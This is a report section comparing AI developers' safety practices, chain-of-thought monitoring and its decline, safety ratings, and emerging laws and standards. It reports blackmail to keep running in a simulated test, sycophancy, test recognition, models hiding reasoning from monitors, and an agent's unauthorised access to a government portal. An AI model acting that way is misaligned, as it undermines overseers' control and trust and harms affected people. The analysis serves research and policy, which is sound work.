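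### Training from feedback

American and Chinese developers both use the standard training pipeline. *Kimi K2* (2025), by the Kimi Team at Moonshot AI in Beijing, describes pretraining a model on 15.5 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), then training it further in several stages, including reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments. According to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, by giving the earlier Kimi K3 much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. OpenAI and DeepSeek follow a similar sequence, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also described using reinforcement learning.

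But companies can use the same training stage for different purposes. OpenAI's reward signals include whether an answer is safe, whereas Moonshot presents its reinforcement learning mainly as a way to make the model better at coding and other work. Their shared use of reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that their alignment would fail in the same way. Whether it would depends on the training examples, the instructions to raters and the weight of each reward signal, which companies rarely publish in full.

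### Written codes of behaviour

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a long document about how their models should behave. Claude's constitution mostly explains Anthropic's reasons and aims to give Claude good values and judgement, though it also includes a few absolute prohibitions. For now, it places support for human oversight above Claude's other values. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) relies more on a chain of command, in which OpenAI's rules take priority over instructions from businesses that build on the model, and the businesses' instructions normally take priority over the user's. It also forbids models to adopt goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown.

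These approaches could fail in different ways. If Anthropic has instilled subtly wrong values, Claude might act on them without being asked. A model that only follows ranked instructions has less reason to do that, but it offers less protection when the instructions are harmful and no fixed rule covers the case. The difference matters much less if a model learns early on only to appear to follow its code, because that would defeat both approaches.

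Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September 2026. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct* (THE Journal, 2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and Microsoft had not yet used it in training. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic therefore agree to some extent on what they want from their models, but they need not use the same training technique. OpenAI has trained models to recall written safety rules and reason about them before answering, while Anthropic has also trained Claude on documents about its constitution.

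### Filters, internal checks and safety cases

Some developers remove dangerous material from the training data so that a model has less chance to learn it. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss (2025), a pair of models that anyone can download, describes filtering out some material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In 2026, Moonshot did the same with material on cyberattacks, but neither company's filter covers both kinds of material.

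Interpretability research looks inside a model to find out how it produces its answers. Anthropic used it in its pre-release assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found internal signs that the model recognised when it was being tested. When researchers suppressed these signs, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. OpenAI has proposed using the internal patterns behind emergent misalignment as an early warning. Such checks can catch problems that conversation with the model would miss, so whether a developer makes them is potentially an important difference between companies.

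For its most advanced work, OpenAI now prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. More companies have a safety framework, which describes how they will assess and manage severe risks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, assessed nine developers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and reports that the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have not published a safety framework.

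| Practice | What developers share | What differs | What they mostly don't disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback training | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | How much of it concerns safety, and who or what rates the answers | Training examples, instructions to raters, weights of reward signals |
| Written codes | Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft (in draft) all stress human control | Values and judgement at Anthropic, ranked instructions at OpenAI | How closely a trained model's behaviour depends on the text |
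| Data filtering | OpenAI and Moonshot have removed dangerous material | Weapons material at OpenAI, cyberattacks at Moonshot | The full filters, and how much gets past them |
| Interpretability checks | Anthropic and OpenAI both look for internal signs of misbehaviour | Use in assessing a release or mainly in research | How much weight the results carry in decisions |
| Monitoring of visible reasoning | Researchers at several leading companies recommend it | How far a company also monitors actions and internal activity | How often monitors miss misbehaviour in real use |
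| Safety cases and frameworks | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI publish frameworks | Limits on risk, outside audits, who can stop a release | Plans of companies with no published framework |

The table compares what companies report, and they may not do everything they describe. The Future of Life Institute has to assume that official reports are truthful, and often can't tell whether a company has a poor safeguard or has a good one but disclosed little about it. Its reviewers found that the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI made reassuring public statements that didn't match their companies' conduct.

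Even a complete description of each method would not show whether the methods fail together. Two companies could write very different codes and then use the same AI model to rate their training examples, or they could describe different procedures in nearly the same words. Running the same attacks against every company's models would give more direct evidence.

### Visible reasoning as a shared dependence

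Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A second model can read these steps and flag any that reveal an intention to misbehave. In July 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations jointly recommended investing in this kind of monitoring (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*). They called it promising but imperfect, warned that it could be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

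Monitoring models' reasoning has since become an important safeguard. OpenAI calls the ability to monitor models a "core pillar" of its safety cases in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), and acknowledges that it has relied partly on visible reasoning to monitor them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers typically use one advanced model to check the actions and reasoning of another.

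The safeguard is now weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at UK AISI (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are declining, some faster than they had expected. UK AISI concludes that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

Companies could weaken the same safeguard, the monitoring of models' written reasoning, at about the same time without copying one another, because the causes are probably common to most developers. OpenAI studied how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what their written reasoning shows. Better pretraining and some design changes strengthened the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could strengthen the second. OpenAI considers these measures imperfect,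 but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. Every developer wants better pretraining, and Moonshot has also greatly increased its reinforcement learning.

Losing a shared safeguard does not by itself make every system fail. Suppose safety training has an independent 10% chance of failing at each of five developers, and monitors miss one such failure in ten. Each developer then has a 1% risk of an undetected failure, and the chance of at least one undetected failure is about 5%. If every developer's monitors began missing half of such failures, those figures would rise to 5% and about 23%. All five would still be very unlikely to fail together. But if their training always failed together and their monitors always missed the same signs, the same decline in monitoring would raise the chance of all five failing undetected from 1% to 5%.

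A common rule may help keep models' reasoning visible. A company that gave up visible reasoning for a faster or more capable model might gain customers, which would give its competitors a reason to follow. An agreement to preserve visible reasoning would reduce that pressure. Variety is more useful in the safeguards companies add, such as monitors that examine actions or a model's internal activity. Companies might also use monitors from a different model family than the model being monitored, since AI judges tend to accept mistakes like their own.

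None of this protects people from a downloaded model running on someone else's computer. The developer cannot read the model's reasoning there, so safety depends on how the model was trained and on the person who runs it.

### How far apart developers are on safety

If all developers were already about equally careful, there would be little to gain from raising the floor. The ratings and tests suggest otherwise. For the 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. It also collected scores from several test suites:

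- HELM Safety combines five tests covering jailbreaks, social bias and other problems. A higher score is better.
- AIR-Bench measures how often a model appropriately refuses requests, using 5,694 tests in 314 risk categories. A higher score is better.
- The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) suite covers problems such as lying under pressure and attacks on AI agents. A lower score is better.

The table also includes ratings from the institute's 2025 index, which uses the American university grade scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

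| Developer | Expert rating, mid-2025 | Expert rating, mid-2026 | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | CAIS suite (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 57.7 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | not available | not available | not available |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 54.5 |
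| Alibaba | not rated | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 56.3 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 60.2 |
| Mistral | not rated | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 69.3 |

Small differences between the test scores mean little, partly because some averages leave out tests. Google's HELM average omits the bias test, on which Google's recorded score was zero, and Alibaba's CAIS average omits the attacks on agents. But Mistral, a French company, had the worst average on every suite. It scored 0.47 on HELM's test of resistance to jailbreaks, compared with 0.99 for both OpenAI and Alibaba.

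The expert ratings and the test results sometimes disagree. Alibaba had the best HELM score and Z.ai the best AIR-Bench score, but the experts gave both companies a D− overall. In the CAIS test of lying under pressure, where lower scores are better, Z.ai's model (15.8) did slightly better than Anthropic's (17.1). A company can evidently produce a model that is good at refusing harmful requests without publishing a safety framework. Such a company may have good procedures that it hasn't disclosed, or it may have learned to do well on familiar tests without becoming equally careful about other risks.

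The gaps between companies are much larger in some tests than in others. On a set of simple harmful requests in HELM, all eight companies with results scored between 0.81 and 1.00. In the CAIS test of attacks on AI agents, where lower is better, OpenAI scored 41.5 and Anthropic 44.5, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all scored between 90 and 91. On expert virology questions that specialists had marked for refusal, where lower is also better, Anthropic scored 42.3, xAI 43.9, OpenAI 84, and the other five between 98 and 100. Bringing every company up to the standard of the best would therefore achieve more for agents and specialist knowledge than for ordinary chat.

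Protection against determined attackers also varies between companies, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). Testers found a way past every system's safeguards. However, the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement.

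The institute's findings on open models strengthen the case for raising minimum standards. The two companies it rates lowest, Mistral and DeepSeek, both release the weights of their best models, as does Z.ai. None of the three includes safeguards designed to survive further training by a user. A developer can fix a weakness in a model it hosts, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

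Publishing good practice has not been enough to bring the weakest developers up to standard, and the ratings show no sign that they are catching up quickly on their own. Six of the seven companies rated in both years improved, while xAI's rating fell by almost half. The lowest score rose only from 0.37 to 0.47, and the gap between best and worst narrowed only from 2.27 to 2.19. The institute changed some indicators and reviewers between the two editions, and part of xAI's fall may reflect poorer disclosure, since it did not return the latest survey.

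Better common tests could make the comparison more reliable. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines refusal of harmful requests with willingness to answer similar harmless ones, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. The company tests closed models through their developers' own services and open models without added safety filters, because those are the conditions a motivated attacker would face. A low score for an open model may therefore reflect missing filters as well as weaker training. The index starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out bias, manipulation and other areas that depend on judgement. Developers can agree on a minimum standard for the widely condemned harms without training their models to handle those other areas the same way.

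### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

In mid-2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some external filters relaxed, and published the results as *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025). OpenAI found that Claude models were good at deciding which instruction to follow when instructions conflicted, but easier to jailbreak than its own reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes.

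Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely to help with harmful requests. A model's developer was therefore a poor predictor of its behavior, as in the studies of shared wrong answers.

The two companies' models also shared some failures. Every model Anthropic tested, from either company, sometimes tried blackmail in a simulated scenario to keep itself running. All except o3 were sycophantic to some degree. Separate alignment work at two of the most careful developers had not removed these weaknesses, which supports the idea that some behaviour is hard for any developer to train away.

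The exchange shows the value of using tests designed by someone else. OpenAI had released its sycophantic update that April without a test for sycophancy, while Anthropic's tests included one. A competitor's researchers may share many of a developer's assumptions, but they are less likely to have overlooked exactly the same problem.

### How safety practices spread

In July 2026, British and American government testers published a preliminary assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3. *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* (Callahan, 2026) reported that the model's safeguards had failed to stop it from helping with offensive cyber operations. Moonshot then released the weights, which allowed people to run the model without any filters the company used on its own service.

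Moonshot was more cautious with K3.1 Pro. It removed data related to cyberattacks from both the training text and the exercises for reinforcement learning, while trying to preserve ordinary programming skills, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

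| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts prevented only about a sixth of the increase from K3 to the unfiltered version. Since K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, it probably kept much of what K3 had learned about hacking. Anyone with enough skill and computing power could also try to train the missing abilities back in. Removing data may still be worthwhile for an open model, because users can't simply undo it the way they can switch off an external filter.

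Moonshot said it aimed to avoid advancing what freely available models can do in cyberattacks. By its own measurements it succeeded, since DeepSeek's open model scored higher. But if each company promises only that its models will be no more dangerous than the most dangerous open model, one careless release raises the limit for all of them.

It is also unclear whether Moonshot was copying other developers. The company was under pressure after the assessment of K3, and China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools the week before the release. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute notes that companies expanded their safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Some apparently voluntary convergence may be a response to the same outside pressure.

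Companies can also converge on weaker standards. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their systems approached certain danger limits, and that some made their commitments depend on what competitors do. A developer has less reason to keep a burdensome precaution when its rivals relax theirs. Without an agreed minimum, careful developers can end up lowering their standards to match the others, instead of raising the others' standards as the case for convergence assumes.

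The three companies with the highest expert ratings have begun to cooperate more closely. In September 2026, an OpenAI executive revealed that the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks, and compared this to the way airlines and manufacturers share safety improvements (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). Sharing tests and reports of failures would let each company correct its own mistakes sooner. But settling on the same training methods may remove useful differences between relatively careful developers without helping the weakest ones.

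## What laws and standards make uniform

Publishing good practice has not brought the weakest developers up to the level of the strongest, so legislators have begun to make some safety practices compulsory. Their rules mostly make developers more alike in how they assess, document and report risks. The main laws and standards in place in late 2026 do not prescribe an alignment method, and neither do the leading bills, judging by their published terms. But several contain wording or grant powers that could push companies towards the same techniques.

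Besides process standards and method standards, some rules contain outcome requirements, which set a result such as an acceptable level of risk.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry what the law calls systemic risk, which in practice means the most capable models. Article 55 requires these companies to evaluate those models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

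Most of that chapter's ten commitments are process standards. A signatory writes a safety framework and reassesses it at least once a year. It studies four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. It tests each model, normally brings in outside evaluators and sends a report to the EU's AI Office. If something goes seriously wrong, it has two to fifteen days to make a first report, depending on the harm.

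Signatories must also meet outcome requirements. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, although it writes the criteria itself. Its safeguards must withstand jailbreaks and similar attacks.

The Code offers only examples of alignment techniques, such as filtering the training data, fine-tuning a model to refuse some requests, monitoring its inputs and outputs, and using techniques that give quantitative guarantees about behaviour, which is roughly what Scientist AI aims for. The Code is much more specific about computer security. It lists measures for protecting a model's weights from theft, and a company that departs from one of them must achieve the same objective in another way. This difference makes sense because engineers have decades of experience protecting files and much less aligning AI systems.

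The Code's use of "state-of-the-art" also creates less pressure to imitate than the term suggests. Its glossary defines best practice as what the providers of these models accept as working best, and the state of the art as going beyond that, so copying competitors should not be enough. The introductory text adds that companies should get credit for achieving equal or better safety by other, more efficient means, though this is weaker than a commitment.

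### State laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". They must also publish a report on each new model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

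All of these are light process standards. A company with an unusual alignment technique can comply by describing it truthfully. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and co-authors, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law lets companies design their own risk management and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. One weakness is that companies have a reason to promise little, because they break the law if they don't follow their own frameworks.

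New York's legislature originally went further. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 set an outcome requirement by prohibiting the release of a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Amendments agreed with the governor removed that prohibition and brought the law close to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and the state's Department of Financial Services will house a new oversight office. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

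### Technical standards

International standards bodies have also focused on process. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI, and requires policies, risk assessments, internal audits and regular management reviews. An annex lists 38 controls, but an organisation can leave out any of them if it explains why. Outside auditors can certify that a company meets the standard, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. ISO/IEC 23894, also published in 2023, gives guidance on risk management and does not offer certification.

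The auditor for an ISO certificate checks whether a company has a procedure for managing risk and follows it. Two companies could therefore hold the same certificate and align their models in completely different ways, or both use the same flawed technique.

The European bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting standards to support the AI Act, starting mainly with high-risk uses such as hiring and credit. Their draft on quality management went out for public comment in October 2025. It is also a process standard, covering things like documentation, testing procedures and monitoring after release. A standard for general-purpose models would matter more to this question, because Article 55 would give companies that followed it a legal presumption of compliance.

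### Bills and plans in December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three US federal bills that would go beyond the state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. Its July text, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, would require larger developers to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow it. The very largest would also need an assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation, which would propose its own tests and methods when it applied for a licence.

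Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to the press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect make the Trump administration's current approach official.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight. The power to require oversight comes closest to a method standard. Some researchers hope to have AI systems do most alignment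 research, and a strict oversight requirement could prevent every developer from taking that approach.

New rules are also coming from outside Congress. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads the force. Australia announced six obligations for developers of the most advanced models in November, after an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government Medicare portal. These developers would have to maintain security, manage serious risks, accept independent evaluation, report incidents, publish frameworks and update their practices as standards evolve. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expects a bill in early 2027.

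| Text | Process standards | Outcome requirements | What favours common practice | Room for a different technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, safety chapter | Framework, evaluations, reports | Acceptable risk by the company's own criteria, robust safeguards | "State-of-the-art" frameworks and tests | Safeguards given only as examples |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Published framework, model and incident reports | None for a model's safety | References to standards and best practices | Company describes its own approach |
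| ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, risk assessments, audits | None for a model's safety | List of 38 controls | Company can justify leaving out a control |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Framework, yearly audit, licensed verifiers | Expected benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | "Widely-accepted" best practices, generally accepted auditing methods | Verifiers propose their own methods |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Evaluators inside companies, frameworks, incident reports | Government safety standards | One agency sets the standards | Depends on those standards |
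| MONITOR Act | Independent testing | Approval before release | One licensing system | Depends on the criteria for approval |
| Australia (planned) | Security, evaluation, incident reports, frameworks | Not yet specified | Duty to follow standards as they change | Not yet specified |

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. No report of a launch had appeared by early December. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the body's expected work, all of which concerns process: setting standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certifying outside auditors.

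The companies modeled the new body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. But US law requires most brokers to join FINRA, while a careless AI developer could stay out of the new body, which would then do little for minimum standards.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Cohere has a commercial interest, but the objection is reasonable because engineers at three companies will probably design tests that suit the systems they know, even if they intend to be fair.

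### How rules about process can narrow technique

A company is usually safer legally if it does what others do. Under Article 55, a signatory can rely on the EU Code to show that it complies. A company may follow neither the Code nor a European standard, but it must then demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission.

A made-up example shows how this could lead a company to choose the worse technique. Suppose the usual technique fails 6% of the time and an unusual one fails 5% of the time. Courts impose a $1 billion penalty in 20% of failures if the company followed common practice, and in 80% if it did something unusual. The expected penalty is then $12 million (0.06 × 0.2 × $1 billion) for the usual technique and $40 million (0.05 × 0.8 × $1 billion) for the better one. The unusual technique would have to fail less than 1.5% of the time to have the lower expected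 penalty.

Companies expanded their safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, which is some evidence that the law affects what they write down. There is no evidence that legal risk has changed anyone's choice of alignment technique. The current rules may be too new and too open-ended for such an effect to be visible.

Audits could also push developers toward the same methods. The FRONTIER Act requires the annual audit to follow "generally accepted auditing approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". There may be no generally accepted way to audit a technique that few companies use, so a developer might avoid it. A verifier can also lose its licence if a model it has approved turns out to be unsafe, unless its report had identified the problem. This gives verifiers a reason to look for unusual faults, but also to prefer methods that other verifiers would defend.

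In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Rubio-Licht (2026) reports that Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology fears outside evaluations could become a "checkbox exercise". Bogen thinks these evaluations need measurement standards, a duty to fix faults and a clear division of responsibility. Her warning draws on experience in finance and aviation, and there is little evidence yet from AI. The White House deadline may soon provide some. If many developers have to find auditors within weeks, they will probably hire from the same small group, and whatever that group overlooks will go unnoticed at all of those developers.

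The evidence is better for shared benchmarks, since Anthropic's blackmail experiments showed that a company can train to a test. The AI Act's reference to standardised protocols could encourage this. The EU Code also lets a company skip some outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the full process. One condition is that the new model has no known differences in design or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk. This saves effort on minor updates, but a company that changes its alignment technique may have to do more testing than one that keeps it.

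Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers could each use different tests, at least above the common minimum. Elon Musk has proposed that American and Chinese companies test one another's models before release, which would be a wider version of the exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI.

Compliance costs could make small developers copy large ones, because buying a ready-made safeguard is cheaper than developing a new one and explaining it to a regulator. For now, the rules mostly exempt small companies. The FRONTIER Act's framework duty applies only to developers that over three years had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Licensed verification starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Direct compliance costs therefore don't yet do much to reduce the diversity of small developers' methods, but there are no good figures on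 indirect effects.

The exemptions are a bigger problem for the legal minimum. A company must exceed both of the FRONTIER Act's financial limits before the duty applies, so one that spent $5 billion on development but sold almost nothing would be exempt. The bill also lets the regulator raise the limits on revenue, spending and computing power, but not lower them. If better algorithms and distillation make powerful models cheaper to develop, a growing share of them could fall outside the law.

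The clearest evidence is that governments copy one another. Ziosi and co-authors note that SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said would "federalize" all three state laws. The draft came only a few weeks after the Illinois bill passed, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July text of the FRONTIER Act repeats SB 53's wording that large developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. It also replaces "industry-consensus" best practices with "widely-accepted" ones, which hardly changes the meaning.

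When states copy an existing law, companies don't have to prepare different paperwork for each state. So far, copied laws have spread process standards, not alignment techniques. But they can also share weaknesses. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ training operations, so neither would cover a dangerous model trained with fewer.

### Are standards premature?

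Governments have to act before they know which safety methods work. Ziosi and co-authors write that an early rule may entrench an ineffective policy, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is partly an attempt to escape this dilemma by making companies produce evidence that can inform later rules. A duty to report incidents is useful whichever alignment technique turns out to be best, so governments have little reason to wait for the science before introducing it.

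Supporters of faster action want more than disclosure. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate's leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organisations called for binding government safety standards and compulsory independent audits. They argued that companies set the limits of their own voluntary commitments. They also asked Congress to set a minimum that states could exceed. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, likewise calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

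New rules also take effect slowly. The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months. If legislators waited for mature alignment methods, the rules could come years too late.

Governments can still intervene while legislation waits. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's model Fable that amounted to an order to withdraw it from the public. LawAI calls the result a de facto licensing regime and considers federal legislation urgent. Officials acting in an emergency, without written criteria, may be less likely to tell a new but sound method from a careless one.

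Still, laws and standards risk entrenching methods that later prove inadequate. If legislators in 2024 had required the best safety training then available for chat models, companies could have complied fully and still missed the gap that appeared once their models began to act with tools. A 2025 law requiring developers to rely on monitoring their models' written reasoning would now bind them to a safeguard that is weakening.

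In the second example, however, a rule to keep reasoning visible might have slowed the decline. An early rule's effect depends on whether it protects an option or commits everyone to relying on it.

Weak laws can also become entrenched. In October 2026 a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to legislators leaked to the press. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could forestall stronger regulation. This political argument applies even to a law that leaves the choice of technique completely open, since legislators who have just passed an AI law may not want to return to the subject soon.

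### Review dates, outcome rules and equivalence clauses

Regular review is the simplest protection against outdated rules. The FRONTIER Act would require the regulator to review its rules for safety frameworks every year. Verifiers would have to explain how their methods would keep up with the technology, and could lose their licences if those methods became obsolete. ISO, by comparison, normally reviews its standards every five years.

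Even a year is a long time in AI, as the leap in hacking ability between Moonshot's two 2026 Kimi models shows. A review may also change nothing, and under the FRONTIER Act the regulator updates the rules only if it considers an update necessary. An expiry date is stronger because the rule lapses unless someone makes the case for keeping it. Expiry dates would suit any clause that names a particular technique, but they would be a poor fit for incident reporting, because that duty does not become outdated in the same way and a lapse would leave a gap in the record.

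Outcome requirements avoid the problem in principle by leaving the technique open, but outcomes are hard to measure. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million uses would therefore take about three million tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble real use. A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them could pass them all and still be dangerous.

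The FRONTIER Act's outcome test is even harder to apply. It requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Nobody can calculate the chance of a catastrophe from a new kind of AI system with much precision, so verifiers would have to judge whether the developer followed good procedures instead. An outcome requirement can therefore turn into a process standard that refers to best practice.

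Equivalence clauses let a company depart from the usual method if it achieves the same result. They work well for computer security, where an expert can often judge whether an alternative safeguard is as good as the usual one. But a new alignment technique has a short track record, and a regulator may ask its developer to prove something that the developer of the established technique never had to prove. It would be fairer to put both techniques through the same tests, including some that neither developer had seen.

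Regulators could also make unfamiliar techniques less risky to accept by requiring common safeguards. A developer could train its model in an unusual way but would still have to monitor it, restrict its access to other systems and report incidents. This would hold the weakest developers to a minimum standard while letting them keep their own training methods.

None of these clauses covers the risk of several systems failing together, because the rules mostly assess one developer or model at a time. Suppose a regulator approves any system with no more than a 5% chance of serious failure. Five systems at that limit would all pass whether they used separate techniques or shared a single flaw, although a shared flaw would make them far more likely to fail together.

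A regulator could test whether different companies' models share weaknesses, without prescribing any technique, by counting how many different attacks are needed to defeat them all. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues did this with pools of open models. The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators would be well placed to do the same, since they would have access to several companies' systems before release. They could then warn every affected developer about a shared weakness and let each find its own fix.

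## Cases from other fields

Farmers, bank regulators, surgeons and cryptographers all adopted common methods on a large scale, and their experience shows when this helped and when it caused trouble.

### One trait in most of a crop

Seed companies make hybrid corn seed by planting two parent lines side by side and letting one pollinate the other. To stop the female line from pollinating itself, they once paid workers to pull off its tassels, the male flowers, by hand. Breeders then found a genetic trait, Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, that left the female plants without working pollen. The trait saved so much labour that by 1970 an estimated 85 to 90% of American corn carried it.

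It also made corn highly susceptible to a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight, until then a minor disease in the United States. In MPR's *Crop seeds, part 1* (1984), Don Duvick, chief corn breeder at the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred, said breeders had not known about this susceptibility. Later research traced both effects to one gene, so breeders could not have kept the benefit and removed the weakness.

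*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) puts the loss from the blight at about 16% of the American crop, or $8 billion in today's dollars. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, gives 15% and $1 billion at the time, while AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* gives 25%. If nearly all of a 16% loss fell on plants with the trait, those plants lost about 18% of their yield on average. Most of the crop therefore survived even though most of it shared the weakness, partly because the fungus needs warm, wet weather.

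The variety of hybrids available to farmers was misleading. In the spring of 1970 Art Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, warned that the hybrids came from many different parent lines but shared this one trait. Separately written computer programs can likewise look independent but contain the same geometry mistake.

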